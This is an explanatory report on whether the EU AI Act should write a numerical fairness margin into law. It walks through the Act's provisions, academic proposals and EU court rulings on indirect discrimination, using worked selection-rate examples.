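# Should the EU AI Act set a mandatory numerical margin for fairness?

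## What the 2021 proposal required on fairness

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the original draft on 21 April 2021. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so that companies selling AI across borders would face one set of rules. Many of the Act's procedures come from product safety law, under which whoever makes a product checks it against legal requirements before selling it, and public authorities can inspect it afterwards. The Commission wanted to use the same procedures for risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination.

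Discrimination does not fit easily into that system. A tester can count how many men and women a recruitment program selects, but someone must then decide how large a gap is too large, and the 2021 proposal gives no figure. It does include duties to look for bias, test the system and keep records of both.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal describes a law that would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Nearly all other systems would have light transparency duties or none.

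An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covered AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where existing EU law already requires the manufacturer to have an outside body check the product, such as a lift, machine or medical device. Article 6(2) covered the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Arguments about fairness mostly concern these uses. The employment area includes software for advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates. The essential services area includes credit scoring, with an exception for small-scale providers that build a scoring system for their own use. The European Commission wrote in the recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the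 articles of an EU law) that it included both because such systems may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination".

The proposal classified AI systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose. The same text-ranking model would be high-risk if a company sold it to sort job applications, but not if the company sold it to sort restaurant reviews.

The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The proposal called the organisation that operates the system its "user". The adopted Act calls it the "deployer", and this report uses that term because it is clearer. If a software company builds a screening tool and a supermarket chain buys it, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that builds its own tool is both. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a chain that substantially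 modifies the tool or uses it for a new purpose also takes on the provider's duties.

Those duties were far heavier than the deployer's. Article 29 required deployers to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data where they controlled the input, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer with reason to think that the system presented a risk had to stop using it and inform the provider or distributor.

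### Discrimination in law and in numbers

The proposal did not define discrimination. The European Commission presented it as a complement to existing non-discrimination law, and under recital 41, classifying a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful under any other rule. The definitions come chiefly from the EU's equality directives on race, employment and gender. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two main forms of discrimination.

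Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. An employer that refuses to hire a woman because she is a woman discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm excludes far more women than men. The company can defend such a rule by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify.

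Computer scientists start from the other end, with the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rate is 30% for men and 24% for women. Demographic parity is the condition that the two rates are equal:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman}) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})$$

The tool does not meet the condition here. To do so with the same 420 places, it would have to select 28% of each group, or 280 men and 140 women, which would move 20 places from one group to the other.

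How badly it fails can be put as a difference, six percentage points in this case, or as a ratio. The selection-rate ratio divides the rate of the worse-off group by the rate of the better-off group:

$$\frac{120/500}{300/1000} = \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.80$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0 means that the tool selects nobody from the worse-off group.

The ratio measures an outcome but doesn't show its cause. A ratio of 0.80 could arise because the tool marks down applications for coming from women, which would be direct discrimination. It could also arise because the tool favours applicants with no gaps in their employment record. That criterion looks neutral but could exclude more women, and the legal question would then be whether the employer can justify it for that job. Such a ratio therefore can't establish by itself whether anyone has broken the law, though providers,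 regulators and courts can use it to decide where to look.

### Risk management and the threshold clause

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 required a risk management system that ran for as long as the AI system did. Risk management had to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate those that could emerge in normal use and foreseeable misuse, consider new evidence after the sale, and lead to suitable countermeasures. The article did not mention discrimination, which was covered indirectly by recital 43, where the European Commission tied all these requirements to risks for "health, safety and fundamental rights".

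Article 9(7) is the closest the proposal came to a fairness margin. It required providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity being measured, such as an error rate or a selection-rate ratio, and a threshold is the value it has to meet. The proposal does not define "probabilistic", but the natural reading is a limit on a rate or probability, such as no more than five errors in a hundred cases. "Preliminarily defined" means that the limit has to be set before the test begins, so that nobody can choose it to fit the result.

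The wording leaves two gaps. The first is who sets the threshold, since "testing shall be made" doesn't specify who does the testing. Other provisions more or less fill this gap. Recital 42 refers to a risk management system "to be established by the provider", and Article 17 makes both that system and the testing procedures part of the provider's own quality management. So the provider would choose the metric and the threshold.

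The other gap, which is harder to close, is that Article 9(7) does not require any of the metrics to measure fairness. Suppose three providers each have a screening tool with the same ratio of 0.80. The first had set a minimum ratio of 0.90 in advance, so its tool fails. The second had set 0.75, so its tool passes. The third had set a threshold only for accuracy and never computed the ratio. All three could argue that they followed the clause. An authority could reply that 0.75 was not "appropriate to the intended purpose", or that a hiring tool needs some test of group differences. It might well be right, but it could not cite a figure in the law to support its position.

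Article 9(4) put some pressure on providers to make gaps smaller. It required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and to mitigate and control those they could not eliminate. On a strict reading, a provider that could easily raise the ratio from 0.80 to 0.90 should do so, whatever threshold it had chosen. But the same paragraph allowed some risk to remain if it "is judged acceptable" and the deployer was told about it. Again, it did not specify who would judge. Under Article 9(6), testing did not need to go further than the system's purpose required.

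### Data, accuracy and feedback loops

The explicit duty to look for bias was in Article 10 and applied to data. Providers that trained a model had to examine their training, validation and testing data "in view of possible biases", identify gaps and shortcomings, and plan how to address them. The data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the deployer would use the system. They also had to reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of that use, so a provider that trained its hiring tool on applicants in one country would have to consider whether the data suited another.

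This wording is demanding, since hardly any real dataset is "free of errors and complete". The European Commission backed it with the highest fines in the proposal, up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Only the banned practices carried the same maximum. For most other breaches, the maximum was €20 million or 4%.

Accurate and complete data does not guarantee equal outcomes. If an employer favoured men, a model trained on a faithful record of its past decisions will probably favour them too. An examination for bias should reveal this, but Article 10 does not state how much of the bias may remain in the finished product.

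Article 10(5) of the proposal let providers process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as pseudonymisation or encryption. Data protection law tightly restricts the processing of such data, but a provider can't compare selection rates by ethnic origin without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin.

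Article 15 required systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Like Article 9(7), it did not set a number for what was appropriate. Accuracy is also a poor measure of fairness. It measures how often the system's output matches what the provider treats as the correct answer, so a hiring tool can be very accurate while selecting 30% of men and 24% of women, particularly if the "correct" answers are past hiring decisions.

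The article addressed biased outputs in one situation, where a system keeps learning after it is sold and its own results can return to it as new training data. If the screening tool recommends fewer women, the employer hires fewer women, the next batch of data contains fewer successful women, and the updated tool may recommend even fewer. Article 15(3) required providers to address biased outputs from these feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. This clause did not cover tools that stay fixed after the sale, however biased their output.

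Article 13 required the instructions to cover the system's performance for the persons or groups on whom the deployer would use it. The supermarket chain could therefore expect some information about how the tool performs for women, but the provider could choose whether to report selection rates, error rates or something else.

### Documentation of discriminatory impacts

Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation had to contain, comes closer to addressing outcomes than the articles do. Providers had to describe the metrics they used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, "as well as potentially discriminatory impacts". They had to give the system's accuracy for specific groups, the foreseeable sources of risk to fundamental rights and discrimination, and what the system optimises for. They also had to record any trade-offs in their technical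 solutions and include dated and signed test reports.

The third imaginary provider tested only for accuracy, so its file would clearly lack the discriminatory-impact metrics that the Annex calls for. The proposal as a whole is probably best read as requiring a provider of a hiring tool to measure group differences in some way, even though Article 9(7) alone does not. However, the Annex sets no pass mark, so the documentation would be complete whether the provider recorded a ratio of 0.80 or 0.60.

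Providers had to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years. Under recital 79, national bodies that supervise fundamental rights law, including equality bodies, should also have access to it where their mandate requires. The recital does not extend that access to rejected applicants.

### Self-checks, codes of conduct and impact assessments

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues, who later suggest that the law should contain a margin, describe the proposal as introducing "impact assessments accompanied by codes of conduct and externally audited compliance". That description implies a good deal more outside scrutiny of hiring and credit systems than the proposal provides.

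Most of the uses listed in Annex III did not require an external audit. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider had to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43(2) prescribed "internal control", in which the provider examines its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. This rule covered systems for hiring, education, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. For credit scoring by banks, the assessment was part of existing banking supervision procedures.

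The proposal still required some AI systems to be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. This applied only to AI in products that already needed such an examination and to biometric identification, although a biometric identification provider that had fully applied the official technical standards could choose to check itself instead.

The European Commission defended this as a starting point. It argued in recital 64 that professional certifiers knew product safety well, but that the risks here were different and expertise in auditing AI was still new. In its public consultation, more than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured combining self-assessment before sale with official enforcement afterwards. Article 43(6) allowed the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other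 seven areas later.

Under Article 67, a national authority could order corrective measures for a system already on sale, or its withdrawal, even if the system complied with every requirement in the regulation. The authority could do so if the system put at risk the fulfilment of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider whose self-assessment found no problems could therefore still face action over discrimination. But an authority would first have to notice the problem, and then decide whether 0.80 was acceptable without a figure in the regulation to go by.

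The proposal's codes of conduct were for systems that were *not* high-risk, which differs from what the 2023 description suggests. The Commission had compared policy options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems plus codes of conduct for the rest. Article 69 encouraged providers of the remaining systems to adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Codes could also include commitments on matters such as accessibility and the diversity of development teams. A hiring tool was subject to the binding requirements from the start, and a code could not replace those requirements.

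The 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer sets out in writing who may be harmed and how. Article 27 of the adopted Act added that duty. Under the proposal, deployers had to use the provider's information when carrying out a data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection rules already required of them in some cases. Some of the confusion may come from the Commission's own impact assessment, a study of the proposal's costs and benefits that placed no duty on anyone who builds or uses AI.

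Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues are right that the proposal set no mandatory margin, which is the point that matters most for their suggestion. The proposal did set numbers elsewhere. Article 14 required two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it, and certificates from notified bodies could last no more than five years. But it set no number for differences between groups or for accuracy. The European Commission explained in its memorandum that the precise technical solutions could come from standards or from the provider's own engineering knowledge. It valued this flexibility because it would let providers keep up with technical progress.

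The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act in 2024 without setting a figure. The threshold clause remains, almost word for word, as paragraph 8 of *Article 9* in the European Commission's online copy of the adopted text. The rules for the Annex III uses do not yet apply because, according to the National Law Review, an amendment of July 2026 moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

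## The case for writing a numerical margin into the law

In 2023, a year before the Act's adoption, Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggested that the Act should set a margin, and that the margin should affect who has to prove what in court. They were training models under a fairness constraint and had to choose a minimum selection-rate ratio for each one, but the proposed Act gave them no rule for choosing it.

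### The 2023 argument

The argument for a numerical margin starts from the lack of one in the Act, which left developers unable to know what the law expected of them. A margin would guide developers while they design a system. It would also give judges, lawyers and regulators something definite to discuss when someone challenges the system's decisions.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues don't propose a figure, so this example assumes that the Act sets the minimum ratio at 0.80, the value in a US guideline on hiring. If a provider's screening tool had a ratio of 0.85, the court would presume that the provider had complied, and a rejected applicant would have to prove discrimination. If the ratio were 0.75, the court would presume discrimination. EU equality law already moves the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. Under a numerical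 margin, the ratio would determine whether the burden moves, though whether EU law allows this is a separate question.

Proponents expect a numerical margin to make it clear to developers and deployers how to avoid legal trouble. They also expect citizens to face less discrimination, because developers would design their systems to stay within the margin. Individuals and civil society groups would find it easier to bring a case and win compensation.

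Easier access to court matters because discrimination by software is hard to notice and hard to prove. People who never see a job advertisement don't know that others saw it, and those who suspect discrimination rarely have the data to prove it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a similar problem in US law, where claimants bear the burden of proof even though they have less money, expertise and knowledge of the model than the defendant.

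A margin would help these claimants only when the ratio falls outside it. If a tool with a ratio of 0.85 rejected a woman because of her sex, she could be worse off than under a law with no margin, since the defendant could point to the presumption of compliance. It is also unclear whose ratio would count. The presumption depends on what the provider did, but an applicant would normally sue the employer. A tool could have a ratio of 0.85 in the provider's tests and 0.75 among the employer's actual applicants.

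Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues concede that it would be difficult to choose a threshold with a "rigid mathematical formula", a phrase they take from the US Supreme Court. They reason that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means taking account of groups' unequal starting positions as well as treating everyone by the same rule. The correction this requires varies with the group and the decision. They would therefore want lawyers, developers and ethicists who know the particular problem to choose the minimum ratio.

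That is in tension with a single legal margin for every hiring tool in the EU, but the two are compatible if the law sets an outer limit and the experts choose a stricter value where the context calls for one. The phrase "margin of threshold" may refer to this arrangement, but the paper doesn't spell it out.

### Legal uncertainty for firms

Other researchers also complain that firms cannot tell what the law requires, though most of them do not conclude that it needs a number. In *Fairness in KI-Systemen*, a German introduction to the field, Strotherm, Müller and colleagues (2023) wrote that a company could hardly know for certain which definition of fairness would satisfy the draft Act. They expected an answer to emerge over several years from the interaction of companies, courts, politicians, journalists and civil society. A company that wants to sell a hiring tool before then has to risk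 choosing a definition that later proves insufficient. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) raises a similar concern that the draft's rules on sensitive data are binding but vague, which leaves much to providers' discretion and invites inconsistent application.

The adopted text is somewhat more specific. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that Article 10 now requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. But the Act does not define "bias", and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats it as an open question what evidence would show that a provider had done enough. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that EU case law has set no fixed threshold for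 illegal disparity, so providers cannot take a figure from the courts either.

Under the adopted Act, fines for breaching the high-risk obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Paul and Nandy note in *Governance-as-Code* (2026). Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act's ambiguous terms and lack of quantifiable fairness metrics create a liability risk that would deter investment.

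A provider can choose its own threshold, but nobody else has to accept it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a provider that wants every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and tells the deployer that its hiring tool meets this target. The employee who oversees the tool for the deployer would have to consider what EU non-discrimination law requires, and could reject the provider's view of fairness. The provider, the deployer and a court could each apply a different standard to the same tool. A figure in the Act would at least give them all the same starting point.

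How much certainty a numerical margin would add depends on what else the law specifies. Strotherm and colleagues were worried about which definition of fairness would suffice, and a threshold of 0.80 alone does not settle that. The law would also have to name the metric, the groups to compare and the population on which to measure them. Even then, a provider with a ratio of 0.82 could lose a case if the claimant had other evidence. The 2023 suggestion would help the provider by clarifying who has to prove discrimination, but it would not give the provider immunity.

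### Comparable audits, cheaper enforcement and box-ticking

A common threshold would also make audits comparable, because two tools with the same ratio could no longer get different results just because their providers had chosen different thresholds. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) instead proposes supplying the missing benchmarks through more detailed layers of guidance below the law.

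Developers can also exploit the choice of metric, a practice Meding discusses as "fairness hacking". Some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so a model that does badly on one may do well on another, and a developer can report whichever makes the model look fair. A law that fixed only the metric would prevent this, but the developer could still declare 0.60 a pass. Setting the passing threshold in law too would prevent that.

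The most relevant evidence on how much time enforcement takes comes from Paul and Nandy. They translated Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, along with some related duties, into 43 checks that software can run before and after a company deploys a system. They tried the checks on a high-risk advisory chatbot that a team of lawyers and engineers had audited by hand, finding eight problems in 72 hours. The audit with the software found the same eight in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged.

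One of the eight problems was that the company had never tested the chatbot for bias. Paul and Nandy sent it 500 queries that differed only in what they implied about the user, such as age or income. They measured eight features of the answers, including how strongly the chatbot recommended a course of action and whether it emphasised risks or opportunities. Three of these features differed significantly between groups.

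The experiment suggests that checks with a defined pass mark need much less labour than open-ended expert review, but it does not isolate the effect of a legal fairness margin. The labour figures cover a whole audit of one chatbot, and fairness was a small part of it. The pass marks also did not come from the law. Paul and Nandy did not test a numerical margin in the Act, which might save more labour because an authority would no longer have to argue about whether the provider's own threshold was strict enough.

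Finally, vague duties can turn into box-ticking. Meding finds that many of the Act's rules emphasise internal compliance, rely on checklists, and offer few safeguards based on how a system affects people. A provider could complete every checklist item and still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.60, whereas a numerical margin would apply to the tool's results.

This is probably the best argument for a number, although providers can also treat a number as a box to tick. A provider that reaches 0.80 may stop there even if it could get to 0.95 at little cost. The Act's general duty to reduce risks should give it a reason to go further, but a presumption of compliance at 0.80 would weaken that incentive.

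### Later calls for quantified criteria

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make compliance with the Act more quantitative, but none includes a binding limit on differences between groups.

Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public platform on which companies report yearly self-audits. A dashboard would show each system's results on named metrics, such as demographic parity and equalised odds (which compares error rates between groups), and whether an independent auditor had checked them. It would also carry a disclaimer that no AI is completely unbiased. The fairness criteria would depend on the application. Companies would have to name their metrics and report their scores, but the proposal sets no pass mark. Its list of protected characteristics comes from US employment law, so a European version would need a different one.

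Roy, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, propose a new metric. They object that the usual measures can be satisfied while the benefits go mostly to wealthier people in each group. In its simplest version, their metric compares the overall rate of favourable outcomes with the rate for the less wealthy members of each protected group $s$:

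$$|P(\text{favourable}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{less wealthy},\, s)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated gap. If the overall rate is 30% and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the rate for less wealthy women must lie between 25% and 35%. A legislator could write a value for $\epsilon$ into the law, but the authors don't ask for this. They say that the tolerance should ideally be zero and that deployers should set acceptable thresholds for each context in the fundamental rights impact assessment.

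Paul and Nandy do ask for pass marks, but want the provider to declare and justify them. For robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and disturbances, they calculate the threshold as

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the performance the provider claimed in its documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it will tolerate and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is an outside minimum, taken from a published benchmark or a future harmonised standard. If a provider claimed 95%, tolerates a drop of 10 points and faces a floor of 90%, its system has to reach 90%. The floor stops the provider from choosing a very lenient threshold.

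Their fairness test has no such floor. A system passes if none of the eight features shows a statistically significant difference between groups, at a significance level that the provider declares. That level sets how strong the evidence of a gap must be for the system to fail, but it doesn't limit the size of the gap. A system can therefore fail over a trivial gap if the test sample is very large, or pass despite a serious one if the sample is small.

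Only Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set a binding figure, and that figure is a failure rate. The authority would announce the highest acceptable probability of failure before any testing. A system would receive its certificate only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed that figure. They compare this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour, and with speed limits, which reflect how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They think developers should not make this choice, because it is a value judgment that needs public debate.

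Levy and Perl state that their method does not address fairness, but part of their reasoning still applies to it. Deciding how large a gap between men and women to tolerate is also a value judgment, and under the Act the provider is usually the first to make it. The analogy is limited because everyone agrees that an automatic braking system has failed if it does not detect a pedestrian, whereas a gap in selection rates may have a lawful justification.

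### Four forms a margin could take

A numerical margin in the law could take several forms, such as a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects 320 of 1,000 men (32%) and 120 of 500 women (24%), a ratio of 0.75. To meet a minimum of 0.80, the tool would have to select eight more women, which would raise their rate to 25.6%.

If the law banned tools beyond the limit, the provider could not sell the tool until it had raised the ratio. This form would be the easiest to enforce, because an authority would only need to check the number. It would also be the harshest, because the provider could not defend the gap even if it came entirely from a qualification that the job requires. Indirect discrimination law allows that defence.

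Under a rebuttable presumption, the provider could sell the tool and the employer could use it. If a rejected woman sued, the court would presume that the tool had discriminated. The defendant would lose unless it proved that the criteria behind the gap were necessary and proportionate for the job.

Under a duty to explain, the provider would have to state in writing why the ratio is 0.75, what it did to raise it and why it stopped there. It would break the law if its explanation were missing or inadequate, and the ratio by itself would have no effect in court. This form leaves the most room for context, but it brings back the risk of box-ticking, because a provider could use the same standard paragraph for every tool.

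A duty to publish would require the provider to make the ratio public. Employers could then choose a competitor's tool, and journalists or equality bodies could investigate. The law would not need to set a limit, since the provider would have to publish the ratio whether it was 0.75 or 0.95. The dashboard that Teodorescu and colleagues propose comes closest to this form.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues propose a presumption but do not say whether a defendant whose tool falls outside the margin could rebut it. Their support for judging cases in context, and for a proportionality test, suggests that the defendant could. Otherwise, any applicant who sued over the tool with a ratio of 0.75 would automatically establish discrimination. Few employers would then risk using the tool, so the rule would come close to banning it.

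The 2023 suggestion would probably also need a duty to publish the ratio, or at least to disclose it to claimants. A rejected applicant can rely on the presumption only if she knows that the ratio is 0.75, and the suggestion does not add a right to see the provider's documentation.

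## The case for judging each disparity in context

Some researchers agree that developers get too little guidance but still do not want a number in the law. They think EU equality law has no figure for an unlawful disparity because legislators deliberately left that judgment to the courts. On this view, a mandatory margin would replace judges' decisions on the facts of each case with a single decision, made in advance, for every hiring tool in the EU.

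### Contextual equality

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call the existing approach "contextual equality" and describe its flexibility as intentional and advantageous. The EU's main equality rules are directives, which set a result and leave each member state to reach it through its own laws. The EU wrote them in general terms to suit countries with different histories and minorities, and national courts have wide freedom in applying them. How bad a disparity is depends on the kind of harm, on whether it falls on a minority, and on whether it continues an older injustice in that country. Few people would find a ten-point gap in who receives a discount code as serious as a ten-point gap in who receives a mortgage.

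A judge also has to settle several questions before measuring a gap. If a company advertises a job online and filters the applications with software, the comparison could cover everyone the advertisement might have reached, everyone who applied, or only the applicants with the minimum qualifications. Each choice can give a different ratio. Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to answer such questions, and that a developer who fixes a threshold in code implicitly answers them for everyone the system assesses.

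That is a good argument against thresholds chosen by developers, but a much weaker one against a threshold in the AI Act, because the European Parliament and the Council have at least as good a claim to democratic legitimacy as a judge. Wachter and colleagues accept that new EU legislation could change the legal position. The objection to a statutory number therefore has to be that it would lead to wrong decisions.

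Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that no single threshold or metric can represent compliance with equality law, because that law serves several purposes, including redistributing opportunities, protecting dignity and making room for different ways of life. These purposes sometimes require treating everyone identically and sometimes require treating people differently because their starting positions differ. They want developers to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right in the case at hand, instead of what value their fairness metric should have.

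As Weerts and colleagues' point about "levelling down" shows, a ratio can improve without helping the disadvantaged group. The provider of the hiring tool that selects 32% of men and 24% of women could reach a ratio of 0.80 by selecting more women. It could also do so by rejecting 20 more of the 1,000 men, which would lower the men's rate to 30% without benefiting any woman. Weerts and colleagues note that EU case law takes the opposite approach. In *Milkova*, the EU's top court indicated that redressing discrimination means giving the disadvantaged group the advantages that the favoured group already has. In *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, it ruled that an employer could not restore equality simply by withdrawing the benefit. A legislator could add a ban on levelling down to a numerical margin, but an authority would then have to examine how the provider had reached 0.80 and could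 not judge compliance from the ratio alone.

### Seymour-Smith and the two ratios

The European Court of Justice answers questions from national courts about the meaning of EU law, and the national courts then decide the cases themselves. Its judgments on indirect discrimination therefore tend to describe what a national judge should look for and leave that judge to decide whether discrimination occurred.

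The judgment that matters most for numerical margins arose from the dismissals of Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez in Britain in May 1991. Each had worked for her employer for about 15 months. Employees could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer, so the industrial tribunal would not hear their complaints. They argued that the two-year rule, which the government introduced in 1985, discriminated indirectly against women because fewer women than men stayed in a job that long.

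In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, asked the European Court of Justice how large the difference had to be. The European Court set out three proposed tests. The two women argued that, with reliable long-term figures for the whole workforce, anything more than a minimal difference was enough. The British government argued that the impact had to be markedly different. The European Commission proposed that a statistically significant difference should be enough.

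The Court did not express any of these as a figure. It repeated that the national court must check whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can meet the condition. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet it. The Court wrote that these statistics did not appear, "on the face of it", to show a considerably smaller percentage.

Whether the gap looks small depends on which people one counts. If 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, then 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives

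$$\text{met the condition: } \frac{68.9}{77.4} = 0.89 \qquad\qquad \text{did not meet it: } \frac{22.6}{31.1} = 0.73$$

The difference is 8.5 percentage points whether we count the people who had protection or the people who didn't. But with a minimum ratio of 0.80, the two-year rule would pass on the first count and fail on the second. Women were 38% more likely than men to be without protection, which sounds much worse than a ratio of 0.89 for having it.

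The Court wrote that the best approach was to consider both the people who could meet the condition and those who could not, but it then cited only the percentages for those who could. Wachter and colleagues call the full comparison the Court's "gold standard" and complain that the Court has often failed to apply it.

Comparing success rates can give a very different result from comparing failure rates, especially when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. If a bank's software approves 99% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but women are four times as likely to be refused. A statute could avoid the ambiguity by specifying which rate to use, as the selection-rate ratio does by counting favourable outcomes. That choice would still decide some cases, and it is hard to see why the same one should suit both a lender that approves almost everybody and an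 employer that rejects almost everybody.

Two further remarks in the judgment are hard to reconcile with a fixed margin. The Court added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period. Software can easily produce such gaps because it applies the same criteria to every applicant for as long as the employer uses it. A tool whose ratio stayed at 0.93 year after year would satisfy a margin of 0.80 but might still meet this description. The Court also told national judges to check whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected only chance or a short-term development. A large gap may therefore be weak evidence if it comes from one small recruitment round. The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999), lists the degree of disparity and its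 duration among the matters for the national court.

### Percentages in other cases

The Court has relied on percentages elsewhere, and some of them look like thresholds. Wachter and colleagues collected several. In *Moreno*, it was enough that 80% of the people affected were women. In *Gerster* and *Schönheit*, both about part-time workers, the shares were 87% and 87.9%. In *Nolte*, an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court, thought 60% would probably be far too little.

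A developer can't turn these figures into a minimum ratio, because they give the share of women among the people whom a rule disadvantages, and that share depends heavily on how many women there were to begin with. The screening tool that selects 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women has a ratio of 0.80. Women make up only 35% of the people it rejects, so nothing seems wrong by the standard of *Moreno*.

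Wachter and colleagues call the test implicit in these cases "negative dominance": the protected group must make up most of the people harmed. The test works tolerably when the protected group is half the population, as in the early cases about women, but very badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 black employees. If it also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, so the test finds no discrimination, even though the decision harmed every black employee and only a tenth of the white ones. This is a fair warning about thresholds in general, but it counts against the Court as much as against legislators, because judges working case by case had themselves arrived at a rough and poor numerical test.

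In many cases the Court has needed no figures. *Schnorbus* concerned a German rule that favoured job applicants who had completed military service. Only men had to serve, so the disadvantage to women was obvious. The Court held in *Meister* that a claimant may establish indirect discrimination by any means, with or without statistics. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch student who complained in 2022 that the face check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with research on the uneven performance of face recognition, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated. Under a rule that depended on a ratio, she would first have needed the software's failure rates for different groups of students.

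### "Particular disadvantage" and the CHEZ case

The phrase "considerably smaller percentage" encourages a judge to compare numbers. Under the equality directives adopted since 2000, the test is instead whether a neutral rule "would put" people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage", and the directives do not say how large that disadvantage must be. The word "would" suggests that a claimant need not wait until the harm has happened, although Wachter and colleagues find that the Court has not been consistent about this.

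A Bulgarian court asked whether "particular" disadvantage meant only serious, obvious and especially significant cases of inequality. The electricity company CHEZ had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, where residents could hardly read them. In other districts the meters hung below two metres. CHEZ said it did this because people in the district had tampered with meters and connected themselves to the network illegally. Ms Nikolova, who ran a business in the district and was not Roma, complained of discrimination.

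In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that a "particular disadvantage" under EU race discrimination law does not require any minimum degree of seriousness. It means that the measure disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin in particular. The company had placed electricity meters out of reach only in districts where most residents were Roma. Without requiring anyone to calculate the proportions, the Court found that this was liable to affect Roma in "considerably greater proportions", which was enough to show a particular disadvantage.

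*CHEZ* removed one possible minimum without putting a number in its place, which makes it harder to argue that EU law already contains an implicit figure that the AI Act could adopt. The Court kept the comparative language of its older cases, including the phrase "far more persons", so the judgment does not make every small difference suspect.

Which group a disparity disadvantages may matter as well as its size. In *YS v NK*, a measure cut a type of large pension held mostly by men. Advocate General Kokott did not think this put men at a particular disadvantage. They held more of these pensions because they had earned more and occupied more management posts, so the cut did not deepen an existing inequality. Weerts and colleagues conclude from this that courts should ask whether an imbalance reinforces structural inequality. The significance of a ratio of 0.75 would then depend on which group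 was behind and why. The opinion of one Advocate General is weak support for such a broad principle, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court has not followed it consistently.

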